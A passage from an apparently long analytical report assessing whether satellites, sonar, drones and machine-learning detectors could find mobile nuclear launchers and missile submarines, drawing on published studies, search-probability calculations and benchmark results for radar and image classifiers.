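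If launchers kept to roads, an attacker could rule out most of the circle, because Russia has so few roads for its size. The national average for road density is a poor guide, however, because it omits many forest tracks and includes large empty regions where Russia bases no missiles. Forests also give Russian crews cover from radar and cameras. Russia has strong air defences and keeps many of its launchers far inland, so an attacker would have to rely mostly on satellites.

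### More satellites and better software

More satellites would mainly shorten the gaps between images. In the timing example, reducing the age of the last image from 45 minutes to seven cuts the area that the launcher could have reached by about three-quarters. Faster analysis also helps, but less. If a program finds the launcher in a new image in one minute instead of the 10 that analysts need, the area falls by about 40 per cent. The program's advantage is larger when there are thousands of images to search, provided it does not raise too many false alarms.

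Extra satellites also provide more viewing angles, but the number needed rises quickly. By Li's geometry, a satellite that has to be 51 degrees above the horizon to see into a street can watch such streets over only about one-thirteenth of the area it covers on open ground. Watching them continuously would take about 270 satellites instead of 21, or somewhat fewer if some could look along the street.

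Within the radar itself, software matters most when a launcher moves slowly. The Congressional Budget Office thought that separating moving vehicles from the background was arguably the most critical technical challenge for Space Radar. Machine learning might do this better than the methods available in 2007, but it cannot recover an echo that a hillside blocked. A larger antenna would also help.

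The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects the breakthrough to come from combining many sensors, with AI deciding where each should look. For example, a phone signal might show that a crew had left its base, and a program could direct a radar satellite to the roads nearby. This is a fair objection to studies that test radar almost alone, but the institute does not calculate how often the combination would work. Optical satellites cannot track missiles at night or under cloud, and according to the 2021 proposal, radar satellites would then have to track them alone. Jamming the radar satellites would interrupt the tracking. Combining sensors should therefore work best against careless crews or in a country where drones can fly freely.

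AI might also make the satellites cheaper. Pimpale expects that it could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would reduce MacDonald's figure of a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions. His evidence supports a smaller saving. At the two launch companies he examines, research, development and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper manufacturing and components. Pimpale thinks components could become that much cheaper, because much of their price covers design and testing rather than materials.

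Pimpale also assumes that a large radar constellation would find mobile launchers, without calculating its coverage or considering how crews might hide from it. He argues that a state without advanced AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly. That may be true of new submarines, but a state doesn't need AI to build a metal box, plant a row of trees or dig a second tunnel entrance. In Li's calculation, if a box cut the launcher's radar cross-section from 10 square metres to 0.2, the attacker would need almost ten times as many satellites.

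## Studies of submarine detection

No known satellite can detect a submarine at patrol depth, though one might detect a mobile launcher on land. Most underwater sensors can detect a slow, quiet submarine only from a few kilometres away, or a few tens of kilometres in good conditions. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) reviewed the open literature on each detection method and expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain able to retaliate for at least 20 years. Navies keep their best results secret, so some sensors may perform better than the published figures.

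### Why sea water hides submarines

Salt water absorbs radar and most radio waves very close to the surface. Light gets further, but the water absorbs and scatters it, and little remains below 200 metres even in the clearest ocean. Low-frequency sound can cross hundreds of kilometres in deep water. But differences in temperature, salinity and pressure bend its path, so a hydrophone (an underwater microphone) may pick up almost nothing from a submarine that is quite close.

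A missile submarine is a steel vessel about 170 metres long and 13 metres across. It inevitably makes noise, distorts the Earth's magnetic field and leaves a wake. Each detection method relies on distinguishing one of these effects from the many similar ones that have other causes.

### Passive and active sonar

Passive sonar detects sound with a row of hydrophones and emits none. It can pick up the broadband noise of a propeller and the steady tones of pumps and turbines, but it has to separate them from the noise of ships, waves, rain and animals. One array usually gives only the direction of a sound. To estimate the distance, the searching vessel has to manoeuvre or compare directions from several arrays.

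Stefanick reports detection ranges that Chinese researchers calculated in 2021 for American sensors in the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 kilometres wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. The seabed array in their model belongs to SOSUS, a hydrophone network the US Navy built during the Cold War.

| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
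| SOSUS array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

These figures are predictions rather than trial results, and they vary widely because of uncertainty about how sound travels in the strait. If a seabed array could detect a slow submarine at 63 kilometres, two arrays would cover the whole strait. If the detection range were five kilometres, it would take 25 arrays. The figures for slow submarines matter most because a missile submarine on patrol has little need to travel fast.

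Acoustic conditions vary just as much elsewhere. Background noise in the deep South China Sea differs by 20 decibels, a hundredfold difference in power, between winter and summer. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change of direction can weaken a sound by a further 20 to 30 decibels. In the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, shipping has recently raised the noise by about 10 decibels, or tenfold, a decade. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it studied.

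Submarines can be so quiet that they run into each other. In 2009 two missile submarines, the British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. In the Yellow Sea, a sonar working at 10 kilohertz typically has a range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the sonar's depth. The echo has to stand out from echoes off the seabed, the surface and fish. The pulse also reveals the searcher to the submarine, which can hear the sonar from much further away than the sonar can detect it, because the pulse only has to reach the submarine, while the echo has to travel back as well.

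Active sonar reveals the location of its sound source, which is a serious drawback for an attacker in hostile waters but not for a state guarding its own coast. The defender can also put the sound source in one place and silent receivers in others, so an intruder can locate the source but not the receivers.

### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull causes a small distortion in the Earth's magnetic field, which aircraft can detect from about 1,000 metres away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so extending the range to six kilometres would take a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Some people claim that new magnetometers based on quantum effects can reach that range. But CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* points out that such instruments also pick up vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic clutter. Sanchez, in *Assessing the SSBN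 Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (an SSBN is a nuclear-powered missile submarine), concludes that quantum sensors do not address the current technical limits on detection. A submarine's electric field is even harder to use, since natural noise drowns it out beyond a few tens of metres.

A moving submarine also leaves turbulence and underwater waves, which can reach the surface some distance behind it and change the pattern of ripples there. Synthetic-aperture radar can sometimes detect this pattern among wind waves, currents and the wakes of ships. The United States and the Soviet Union researched this method extensively from the 1970s. In a 2017 simulation, Chinese researchers found that radar could identify a wake in the right conditions, but was much less likely to do so if the submarine was slow or deep or the wind was strong. Missile submarines can patrol slowly and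 at depth, and Stefanick found no public evidence that radar can reliably track them in the open ocean.

Laser ranging, or lidar, sends pulses of light into the water and measures the light that comes back. *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) reports that a Chinese institute is developing a satellite laser meant to pinpoint submarines as deep as 500 metres. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at seven kilometres a second would need about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times in one pass, which would take a laser of about two kilowatts. If each pulse lit a spot 10 metres across, one satellite would need about four and a half years to scan 10 million square kilometres once. Clouds would often interrupt the scan, since average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait is between 50 and 80 per cent. Any other object of the right size,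 such as a whale, could cause a false alarm.

### Networks of seabed sensors and drones

A navy can install many sensors if each covers only a few kilometres. *See-through seas* describes the Fixed Distributed System, which the United States and its allies have used since the 1980s. Its hydrophones float on tethers above the seabed, at a depth where they avoid much of the background noise and can detect submarines passing overhead. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on a similar network in the South and East China Seas. Such networks are useful for guarding straits and home waters, where cables can carry the data ashore.

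Underwater drones could extend the search to the open ocean, but they carry little energy. A Chinese naval academy estimated that a large drone with improved fuel cells could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour (five knots). It could follow a submarine at that speed for about 12 days, but at twice the speed it would run out of energy in little more than a day. Since missile submarines stay at sea for much longer, drones would have to take over from one another, and nobody could know in advance where the next handover would be.

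Stefanick estimates how many drones an attacker would need. If a drone can signal for a replacement over a distance of 10 kilometres, the attacker needs one waiting in every 10-by-10-kilometre square of ocean. For a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres, that means about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. A range of 30 kilometres would cut the number to about 11,000, but the signal would have to be louder, and the submarine would probably hear it. Stefanick thinks that even the 10-kilometre signal is unlikely to be covert.

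The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* takes the threat more seriously. It argues that uncrewed vessels are already transforming what states can observe at sea, and that the United States must plan for a day when its missile submarines are vulnerable. Large numbers of drones could map the seabed, lay sensors and watch harbour exits, but following a submarine across an ocean for weeks is much harder.

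### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

The best evidence that a navy can track missile submarines comes from the Cold War. The US Navy's SOSUS network could detect the machinery noise of early Soviet nuclear submarines at very long distances, because a layer of the deep ocean traps and carries low-frequency sound. The network gave a rough position, and aircraft or attack submarines then closed in. American attack submarines also waited near Soviet bases and followed missile submarines from the start of their patrols, which removed the need to search for them. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

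This is a participant's recollection, but it fits Lieber and Press's claim that the United States at times followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. The method depended on American submarines being much quieter than the ones they followed and able to move faster without being heard. They needed the extra speed to manoeuvre while working out the distance to the Soviet submarine.

The Soviet Union eroded both advantages. It built quieter submarines, and its later Akula attack submarines were about as hard to hear as the American Los Angeles class. Longer-range missiles let its missile submarines stay in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, where Soviet ships, aircraft and minefields could protect them. Strategists call such protected waters bastions. In 1986 the US Navy announced that in a war its attack submarines would enter these bastions and threaten the missile submarines there.

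A submarine in a bastion can expose a pursuer by leading it past friendly sensors, a tactic that CIA analysts called "delousing". A hunter that has found nothing also runs a growing risk of being detected as it searches. Suppose a hunter needs 60 days on average to find a missile submarine, and the defender's sensors need 20 days on average to find the hunter. If both searches are random, the defender has a 75 per cent chance of finding the hunter before it finds the submarine. More seabed sensors would raise that figure.

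Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old advantage over Russia or gain a similar one over China. It also has fewer attack submarines for the task, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

### Finding one submarine and holding all of them at risk

A submarine that moves at five knots for 24 hours after its last contact can be anywhere within 222 kilometres of that point, an area of about 155,000 square kilometres. Covering that area would take about 500 sensors, each with a range of 10 kilometres. After another 24 hours, the area would be four times as large.

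Because the circle keeps growing, as it does for a mobile launcher, a hunter has a smaller chance of success with each hour that passes. If the submarine moves at speed *v* and is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, and the hunter searches *w* square kilometres an hour, starting after a delay *t*₀, the chance that it ever finds the submarine is:

1 − exp[−*w* / (π*v*²*t*₀)]

An attack submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour, with a detection range of 10 kilometres on either side, searches 200 square kilometres an hour. The table gives approximate results for the open ocean.

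| Delay before the search begins | Area at that point | Chance for one hunter | Chance for ten hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 270 km² | 52% | over 99% |
| 6 hours | 9,700 km² | 12% | 71% |
| 24 hours | 155,000 km² | 3% | 27% |

A hunter that arrives within an hour has a good chance of finding the submarine, but one that arrives a day later will probably never find it, however long it searches. Patrol aircraft can arrive sooner and search faster, but over a bastion they would have to survive the defender's fighters and missiles.

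A submarine in a bastion cannot keep moving away for ever, so a long search is more likely to succeed. Stefanick imagines 10 American attack submarines hunting five missile submarines in three million square kilometres of water, roughly the size of either the Russian or the Chinese bastions. He assumes that the hunters know which fifth of the area each submarine is in, detect it every time it comes within 10 kilometres, never get a false alarm and face no opposition. Even so, their chance of finding all five is only about 10 per cent within 60 days and 77 per cent within 180.

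A disarming strike requires the attacker to know where all five submarines are at the same moment, so finding each of them at some point in six months is not enough. With Stefanick's figures, a random search takes about 62 days on average to find each submarine. If the attacker could then follow it for 20 days before losing it and starting again, it would be following any one submarine about 24 per cent of the time, and all five at once less than 0.1 per cent of the time. To have an even chance of tracking all five at a given moment, it would have to follow each one for about 14 months on average, far longer than a patrol lasts.

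An attacker that sank each submarine as soon as it was found would start a war while the others were still at sea. In a long conventional war, however, a navy might destroy several missile submarines one after another, perhaps by mistake while hunting attack submarines. Long before all its submarines were gone, the defender might fear that it was losing its ability to retaliate.

An attacker that waits for submarines outside their bases does not have to search for them at random, and this remains the most plausible way to hold a whole fleet at risk. The attacker has to begin in peacetime and catch every departure.

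### What machine learning adds to sonar

A learned sonar classifier usually works on a picture of how loud each frequency is over time, in which the tones of a pump or turbine appear as lines. A neural network can learn from labeled recordings which patterns belong to submarines and which to fishing boats. The network can also monitor thousands of hydrophones at once and learn the normal background at each site. Stefanick reports that such networks can beat conventional classifiers at particular tasks when they have enough training data, and that the most successful ones also use knowledge of ocean physics. Their performance still drops when the signal is weak compared with the noise. He knows of no comprehensive study of how well they perform when noise and sound transmission vary from place to place.

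No classifier can detect a submarine from sound that doesn't reach the hydrophone. Suppose operators set a detector's threshold so that noise alone causes one false alarm in a million checks. If a submarine raises the average score by five standard deviations of the noise, even the best possible detector will catch it about 60 per cent of the time. At twice the distance, the sound is roughly half as strong, the score rises by 2.5 standard deviations, and the chance of detection drops to about 1 per cent. If no sound arrives, the chance of an alarm is the same as for noise alone, one in a million.

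Sensor fusion can recover weak signals. If four hydrophone arrays each receive that 2.5-deviation signal with independent noise, combining their data doubles the effective strength to five deviations, and the chance of detection rises from 1 per cent back to 60 per cent. But this works only if the arrays are close enough together for all of them to receive some sound from the submarine.

The arrays also have to send their raw data to one computer, because an array that reports only what it has classified as a submarine will usually have discarded the weak signal. Seabed cables can carry that much data, but a drone sending messages through water cannot. False alarms also limit detection, because a tracking program can combine several into the path of a submarine that doesn't exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, tracking fails even with unlimited computing power.

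A rough calculation illustrates the possible size of the gradual gains that Sanchez expects from AI. If better software let a hunter detect sounds half as powerful as before, an improvement of three decibels, its range in open water would grow from 10 to about 14 kilometres and the search would take about 30 per cent less time. If ship noise in the Barents Sea kept growing at its recent rate, it would cancel this improvement in about three years. Moving to a noisier place or season could cause a loss several times as large as the gain.

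The defender can also use the software, often with better data, because it can record the background noise in its own waters all year. It can also use a decoy to play recordings of a real submarine. At long range, the decoy may be hard to tell from the submarine because shallow water filters out many of the sounds that distinguish them. Russia is developing an underwater drone called Surrogat to imitate submarines, with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres.

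### The dispute over transparent oceans

Bradbury and colleagues, based mainly at the Australian National University, reached the opposite conclusion in 2020. They judged it at least likely, and from some perspectives very likely, that the oceans would become transparent by the 2050s. They expected better stealth to lower the chance of detection only from very likely to likely, a much smaller effect than it had in the Cold War.

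They used structured expert judgement. At a two-day workshop in 2019 they chose the relevant issues, such as underwater communication and autonomous drones, and estimated how strongly progress in one would drive progress in another. For example, they judged it "likely", meaning about 75 per cent probable, that drones would become good enough for a dense sensing network if underwater communication improved enough. A program then combined the estimates.

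This is a reasonable way to organise opinions about technology 30 years ahead, but it does not show how any sensor would overcome the limits of range and noise. Every outcome in the model also had the same probability before any evidence was added, so a transparent ocean started at 50 per cent even though the ocean is mostly opaque today. Bradbury and colleagues defined a transparent ocean as one in which sensors could detect large objects such as submarines, which is easier than tracking a whole fleet continuously. According to the foreword to their study, the naval historian Norman Friedman had concluded a year earlier, for the same university project, that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable.

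Owen Cote, a submarine specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was another sceptic. Critics had asked whether the new Columbia-class submarines, on which the United States planned to spend about $128 billion, would still be able to hide. In *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, Cote (2019) considered the question fair but argued that past fears of transparent oceans had been unfounded, at least from an American perspective. That record deserves some weight, but it is a weaker guide to submarines due to serve into the second half of the century. Cote also commented on Stefanick's paper, so the sceptics are not fully independent of one another.

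*Prospects for Game-Changers in Detection Technology* (Brixey-Williams, 2020) describes trends that could make submarines easier to find, including the spread of sensor platforms, better signal processing and more persistent observation. Later versions of the argument rely more heavily on AI. Asia Times reported in 2025 that David Stupples, a British engineer, expected AI to fuse data from many sensors and predict submarines' movements. Armed Forces Press (2025) reported a prediction that the oceans might be as transparent to sensors as the skies by the 2030s. Neither report gives a detection range to support its forecast.

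Demonstrations have been more modest. In August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces practised hunting submarines near Vladivostok and shared the tracks in real time. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* calls this an early demonstration of a five-layer network that China plans to extend across several seas. The exercise showed that the two navies could connect their systems. But a navy can share a track only after a sensor has detected something, and an exercise close to shore is a poor test of finding an American submarine in the open Pacific.

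The Guardian describes many recent announcements about quantum sensors, sonar networks and satellite tracking as speculative and notes that most of them come from China. China has an interest in making American submarine crews nervous, but also a strong incentive to build what it announces.

### Which submarines are easiest to find

American submarines have the best prospects of avoiding detection. The Ohio class is probably the quietest of any country's nuclear submarines, and it can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. Stefanick estimates that searching that area would take about ten times as long as searching a Russian or Chinese bastion. American submarines are easier to find as they leave port, so the US Navy escorts them to deep water.

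Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. In 2021 an American general described the Severodvinsk, a Russian attack submarine, as "very quiet, nearly on par" with American submarines, and US naval intelligence judged the Borei missile submarines only slightly noisier than the Severodvinsk. Russian missile submarines patrol smaller and better-known areas than American ones, so Russia depends on protecting them as well as hiding them.

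The evidence on how easily China's missile submarines can be detected is mixed. The CSIS study of a strike on China calls the current ones far noisier than American and Russian ones, and US naval intelligence ranked the Jin class as noisier than Russia's Akulas in 2009. A Chinese source from the early 2000s gave the Jin class a noise level of 120 decibels, compared with the public estimate of 90 to 110 for the Ohio class. If the two figures are comparable, which is uncertain, a hydrophone in open water would detect the Chinese submarine from about 3 to 30 times as far away. But James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Chinese submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. China has also been making them quieter. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) calls the country's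 current build-up arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea power since the Cold War.

These differences limit how far Sanchez's reassuring conclusion generalises, since it covers only missile submarines considered survivable today in that study. A modest improvement in sonar could matter much more against a noisy submarine confined to the South China Sea than against an Ohio-class submarine in the mid-Pacific. The United States would still have to decide whether to use its attack submarines that way. Sending ten to each of the two bastions would occupy 20 of its 50 when it needed them to sink an invasion fleet or protect aircraft carriers.

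The number of submarines at sea matters as well as how quiet they are. Britain may have only one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker would not have to track several at once. In the example of 62-day searches and 20-day pursuits, the attacker would be following that submarine 24 per cent of the time, but would be following all five submarines in a larger fleet at once less than 0.1 per cent of the time. British submarines are quiet and patrol the open ocean, so the first contact would take far longer than 62 days. But if a rival learned to find and follow one, Britain might have no other missile submarine at sea.

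## Tests of learned detectors

A satellite image that contains a mobile launcher helps an attacker only if a person or a computer recognises the launcher. Researchers have tested neural networks on this task, using images from satellites, drones and ordinary cameras. The networks do very well on images like those they trained on, but much worse when the scenery, viewing angle or camouflage changes.

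### The search for missile sites in south-eastern China

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes an early large test, a search for missile sites along the Chinese coast near Taiwan. The researchers trained a neural network at the University of Missouri on satellite images of only 94 such sites elsewhere in China. They shifted, rotated and mirrored each image to make about 9,500 versions of it, and added images of places five kilometres from each site as examples of what to ignore. The network then searched about 88,640 square kilometres, divided into 19.7 million overlapping squares.

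The detector flagged about 9,300 squares, which another program grouped into 2,079 candidate locations. Four people who had never analysed satellite images checked all the candidates in 42 minutes on average. Three students with some experience, searching the same area by eye, took about 57 hours. The review was therefore 81 times faster, but the 42 minutes leave out about 13 hours of computing. With those hours included, the process was only about four times faster, although more computers would have shortened the computing time.

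The reported accuracy of about 90 per cent is an F1 score, which falls with every missed site and every false alarm. It was almost the same for both groups. The four novices found between 11 and 15 of the 16 sites and accepted three false candidates between them. Two expert reviewers found 15 each and accepted none. Nobody using the network could have found the sixteenth site, because the grouping program discarded isolated detections as probable errors. The network had detected that site with a score of 99.999 per cent. An attacker that had to find every weapon would have failed because of this filter.

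These sites are much easier to find than hidden launchers. A typical one has four to six launch pads in a ring, joined by roads, and stays in the same place for years. The ring is often more than 200 metres across, more than ten times the length of a DF-31 launcher.

The study does weaken Loss and Johnson's argument that there are too few images of launchers to train a detector, since 94 examples were enough here. States also have images that the public never sees. Kallenborn mentions news reports of unidentified drones over the American submarine base at Bangor, and a rival could have used such drones to collect pictures. In tests, the network trained only on Chinese sites was 98.2 per cent accurate, compared with about 96.5 per cent for one trained on over 20 times as many sites worldwide. Marcum and colleagues think this is because Chinese sites look more alike, though they had also altered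 the Chinese images in more ways. If they are right, having images that resemble its targets matters more to an attacker than having a large number of images.

### A hundred launchers among a million trucks

In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020), Cannaday, Davis and colleagues calculate that even a detector that is 99 per cent accurate would make about 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres of sharp satellite imagery.

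Suppose 100 launchers are hidden among a million similar trucks. A detector that finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the trucks will raise 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 will be a launcher. If the attacker fired eight warheads at each alarm, the number needed for one continuously tracked launcher in the earlier example, it would need almost 8,800 warheads.

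The table shows what happens if the attacker adds a second sensor with the same error rates, or has people review the alarms.

| Procedure | Launchers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | about 1,000 |
| Two sensors must agree, errors independent | 90 | 1 |
| Two sensors must agree, half the false alarms fool both | 90 | about 500 |
| Either of two sensors is enough, errors independent | almost 100 | about 2,000 |
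| One detector, then human review | 87 | fewer than 1 |

A second sensor can remove nearly all the false alarms, but only if the two sensors misidentify different trucks. A camera and a radar might both misidentify a long truck under a tarpaulin. Requiring two sensors to agree also raises the number of missed launchers from five to ten, which would defeat a disarming strike.

The last row assumes that reviewers do as well as the Missouri novices, who accepted 55 of the 60 real sites they were shown and only three of more than 8,000 false candidates. At their pace, one person would need 22 minutes to check 1,095 alarms, and a launcher could drive 15 kilometres in that time. Ten people could check them in about two minutes. But the novices could see a ring of launch pads, and reviewers may not be able to recognise a launcher under good netting.

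Cannaday and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by extracting more information from the same images. They searched the Missouri area again with a better network, which found all 16 sites and raised 338 false alarms. They then ran separate detectors for launch pads, missiles, launcher vehicles and groups of vehicles at each candidate location. Combining the results cut the false alarms to 39 with all 16 sites still found, or to 11 with one site missed. These were the best of more than 200 combinations tested on the same 16 sites, so results in a new area would probably be somewhat worse.

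The vehicle detector found 99.7 per cent of the launchers in the researchers' own tests. The share fell to 97.5 per cent when they added empty launch pads and missiles to the examples it had to ignore. They suggest that this made the network rely on the vehicle rather than the pad, which a launcher on a forest road would not have.

### Radar networks that recognise the background

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides radar recognition into detection (finding where in a large image a target may be) and classification (naming the target). The usual test of classification is MSTAR, a set of American radar images from the 1990s showing 10 military vehicles. Networks now name the vehicle correctly about 99 per cent of the time.

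In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of each MSTAR image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The ground evidently differed from one type of vehicle to another, and the network had learned the differences. The paper is a single-author preprint, but other researchers have reported the same weakness in MSTAR since 2004.

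Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, collected a newer and much more varied set of images by flying a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. They tested 10 classification methods, changing one condition at a time between training and testing. The table gives the best result in each test; random guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

| Change between training and testing | Best accuracy | Drop in percentage points |
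|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | – |
| Different radar frequency band | 89.2% | 7 |
| Different radar polarisation | 84.6% | 12 |
| Steeper viewing angle | 43.1% | 53 |
| From open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 63 |
| Vehicle seen from other sides | 29.0% | 67 |

A change of sensor settings therefore lowered scores far less than a change of scenery or viewpoint. In woodland, where crews would most like to hide, seven of the 10 methods scored below 7 per cent. Detectors that had to find the vehicle as well as name it also did badly. The best score fell from 95.5 in familiar conditions to 37.2 in new scenery, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The benchmark does not test a change of season, and Liu and colleagues collected most of their images on dry nights with little wind.

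An attacker would need to tell a launcher from other traffic, which should be easier than identifying one of 40 vehicles, some of which look very similar. The test images were much sharper than most satellite radar images, with a resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres. But a launcher is about four times as long as a car, so at half-metre resolution it would cover roughly as many pixels as a car did in these tests. An attacker would train its detector on as many angles and types of terrain as it could, but the large drops in these tests show how performance can suffer when one is missing.

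Shaya repeated the scenery test with a different training procedure. Accuracy fell from 96.8 per cent on the training terrain to 22.8 per cent on new terrain. Blanking out everything except the vehicle raised accuracy on new terrain to 30.8 per cent, so the background accounted for some of the loss, but most of it had another cause. One possible cause is that the vehicle's own echo changes when trees or buildings stand close to it. A network first trained on about 180,000 other radar images did no better on the new terrain, and relied on the background even more in familiar conditions.

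Viewing angle is easier to plan for, since the attacker always knows where its satellite was. Shaya held the amount of training data constant and found an average accuracy of 57 per cent when the nearest training images were 15 degrees steeper or shallower, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. An attacker would therefore need radar images of each launcher type at closely spaced angles. It could make them with replicas or simulations, but simulated radar images still differ from real ones.

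### Camouflage, adversarial patterns and decoys

Crews camouflage launchers, and the Dutch research organisation TNO has tested how camouflage affects detectors, using close-up photographs taken at ground level. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They then tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers (which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor). The detector did substantially worse on these, even though the vehicles were usually still easy to see. The camouflage mainly hid the details that distinguish one tank from another.

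Stein and colleagues then used image-generating software to paint camouflage onto the training photographs. On a similar 100-point scale, this raised the detector's score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For multi-spectral covers the gain was only 4.4 points, even after they had adapted the software with 14 real examples. The gains give a rough idea of how much the camouflage had lowered the detector's score, although extra training images can help for other reasons too. They also show that an attacker can prepare for camouflage it knows about, though preparing for covers it has rarely or never seen is much harder.

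An adversarial pattern is a design calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes software that makes a vehicle in a digital image look like nearby grass, trees or buildings while keeping its shape, and applies it to two collections of images. Disguising a real vehicle from a satellite this way is harder, because the pattern has to work from many directions, in changing light and under mud. A camera with half-metre resolution blurs any finer detail, and paint does little to a radar echo. The defender also has to guess which network the attacker uses. Ordinary netting avoids most of these problems because it hides the vehicle from both people and programs.

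Decoys do the opposite, causing the detector to report launchers that are not there. Their effect is hard to estimate because armed forces have little reason to publish how well their decoys fool particular detectors. In the truck example, 1,000 decoys that each had an even chance of fooling the detector would add about 500 false alarms, half as many as the million trucks cause. If Geist is right that AI will improve deception, more of the decoys would succeed.

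### Confidence scores and explanations

A detector that often fails would be less dangerous if its scores showed when it was likely to be wrong. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 90 per cent of the alarms with a score of 0.9 are correct.

By this standard, the Missouri network's scores were badly wrong. All 2,079 candidates came from detections with scores of at least 0.99, but only 15 candidates, or 0.7 per cent, were missile sites. The main reason is that one training image in five showed a site, while in the search area only about one 256-metre square in 85,000 contained one. If a score of 0.99 was correct for the training data, an image with that score in the search area had only about a 0.5 per cent chance of showing a site, close to the actual 0.7 per cent.

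An attacker can make this correction if it knows roughly how many launchers and trucks there are. It cannot do the same for a new kind of netting, because it has no record of how often the detector is right about launchers under that netting.

Shaya's work suggests that a detector may give no warning in such cases. In one experiment, the network had seen 30 types of vehicle from the test angle and 10 types only from an angle 45 degrees away. It named those 10 correctly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when it had seen no vehicles from the test angle. It mistook almost 90 per cent of the images of those 10 types for one of the 30 familiar types. It was right about the familiar types 69 per cent of the time, so a user might think it was working reasonably well. Shaya describes the mistakes as confident, but counted only the wrong names and did not measure the network's confidence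 scores. The proposed remedy is to send an image to a human analyst whenever its angle is far from any in the training set.

Explanation methods try to show why a network gave its answer. A common one colours the parts of an image that most affected the score. Shaya cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing, who applied this method to a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy on MSTAR and found that it relied on the background for six of the 10 vehicles. This serious flaw was not apparent from the accuracy figure. Blanking out the vehicle exposes the same flaw and also measures how much the network relies on the background.

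An operator judging a single alarm can use the map to see where the network found its evidence. If the map highlights a dark shape at the edge of a clearing, the operator still has to decide whether the shape is a launcher. The map helps most when it highlights something plainly irrelevant, such as a hedge. The Missouri experts had no such maps, but they accepted no false sites because they could check each candidate by looking at it. Explanations would be most valuable when operators cannot make that check, but that is also when operators are least able to tell a good explanation from a misleading one.

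### Why test results do not carry over to war

A rival's full wartime dispersal has never happened, so nobody has labelled images of one. An attacker could use peacetime images instead, but a launcher is labelled only if someone found it, and collecting more images would not remove that bias. Marcum and colleagues could count a missed site only if it was among the 16 they knew about. They had good reason to think their list was complete, since nine people had searched the area with or without the network. But the best-hidden mobile launchers are the least likely to be in any test set, so the measured miss rate will usually be too low. A spy or an intercepted message might reveal some of these launchers, but probably not all.

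Test results can also be too pessimistic. In tests, the Missouri network wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of images that showed no site. In the actual search it flagged less than 0.05 per cent of all squares, probably because much of the area looked nothing like a missile site. The attacker cannot tell in advance whether its own test results will be too optimistic or too pessimistic, or by how much.

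In the earlier attack calculation, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of identifying each launcher left 23 out of 100 intact. The best result on new terrain in Liu and colleagues' tests was 33.6 per cent. If the attacker's chance fell to that level, 73 launchers would survive. The true number of survivors could be between 23 and 73, or outside that range.

In a long conventional war, the attacker could retrain its detector once its drones or troops had confirmed a few launchers under new netting. The TNO experiments suggest that a few dozen real photographs can help. Retraining would force the defender to change its camouflage again. An attacker planning a surprise strike would get no such photographs before it had to rely on the detector.

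## Missile-launcher hunts and attacks on strategic forces in war

No state has tried to destroy another's mobile nuclear missiles. But air forces have hunted conventional missile launchers in Iraq and Iran, and Ukraine has attacked Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. In Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2026, missile fire fell sharply soon after the hunt began. For both wars, later assessments put the number of launchers destroyed far below the attackers' claims, although American commanders dispute this for Iran.

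### The search for Scuds in 1991

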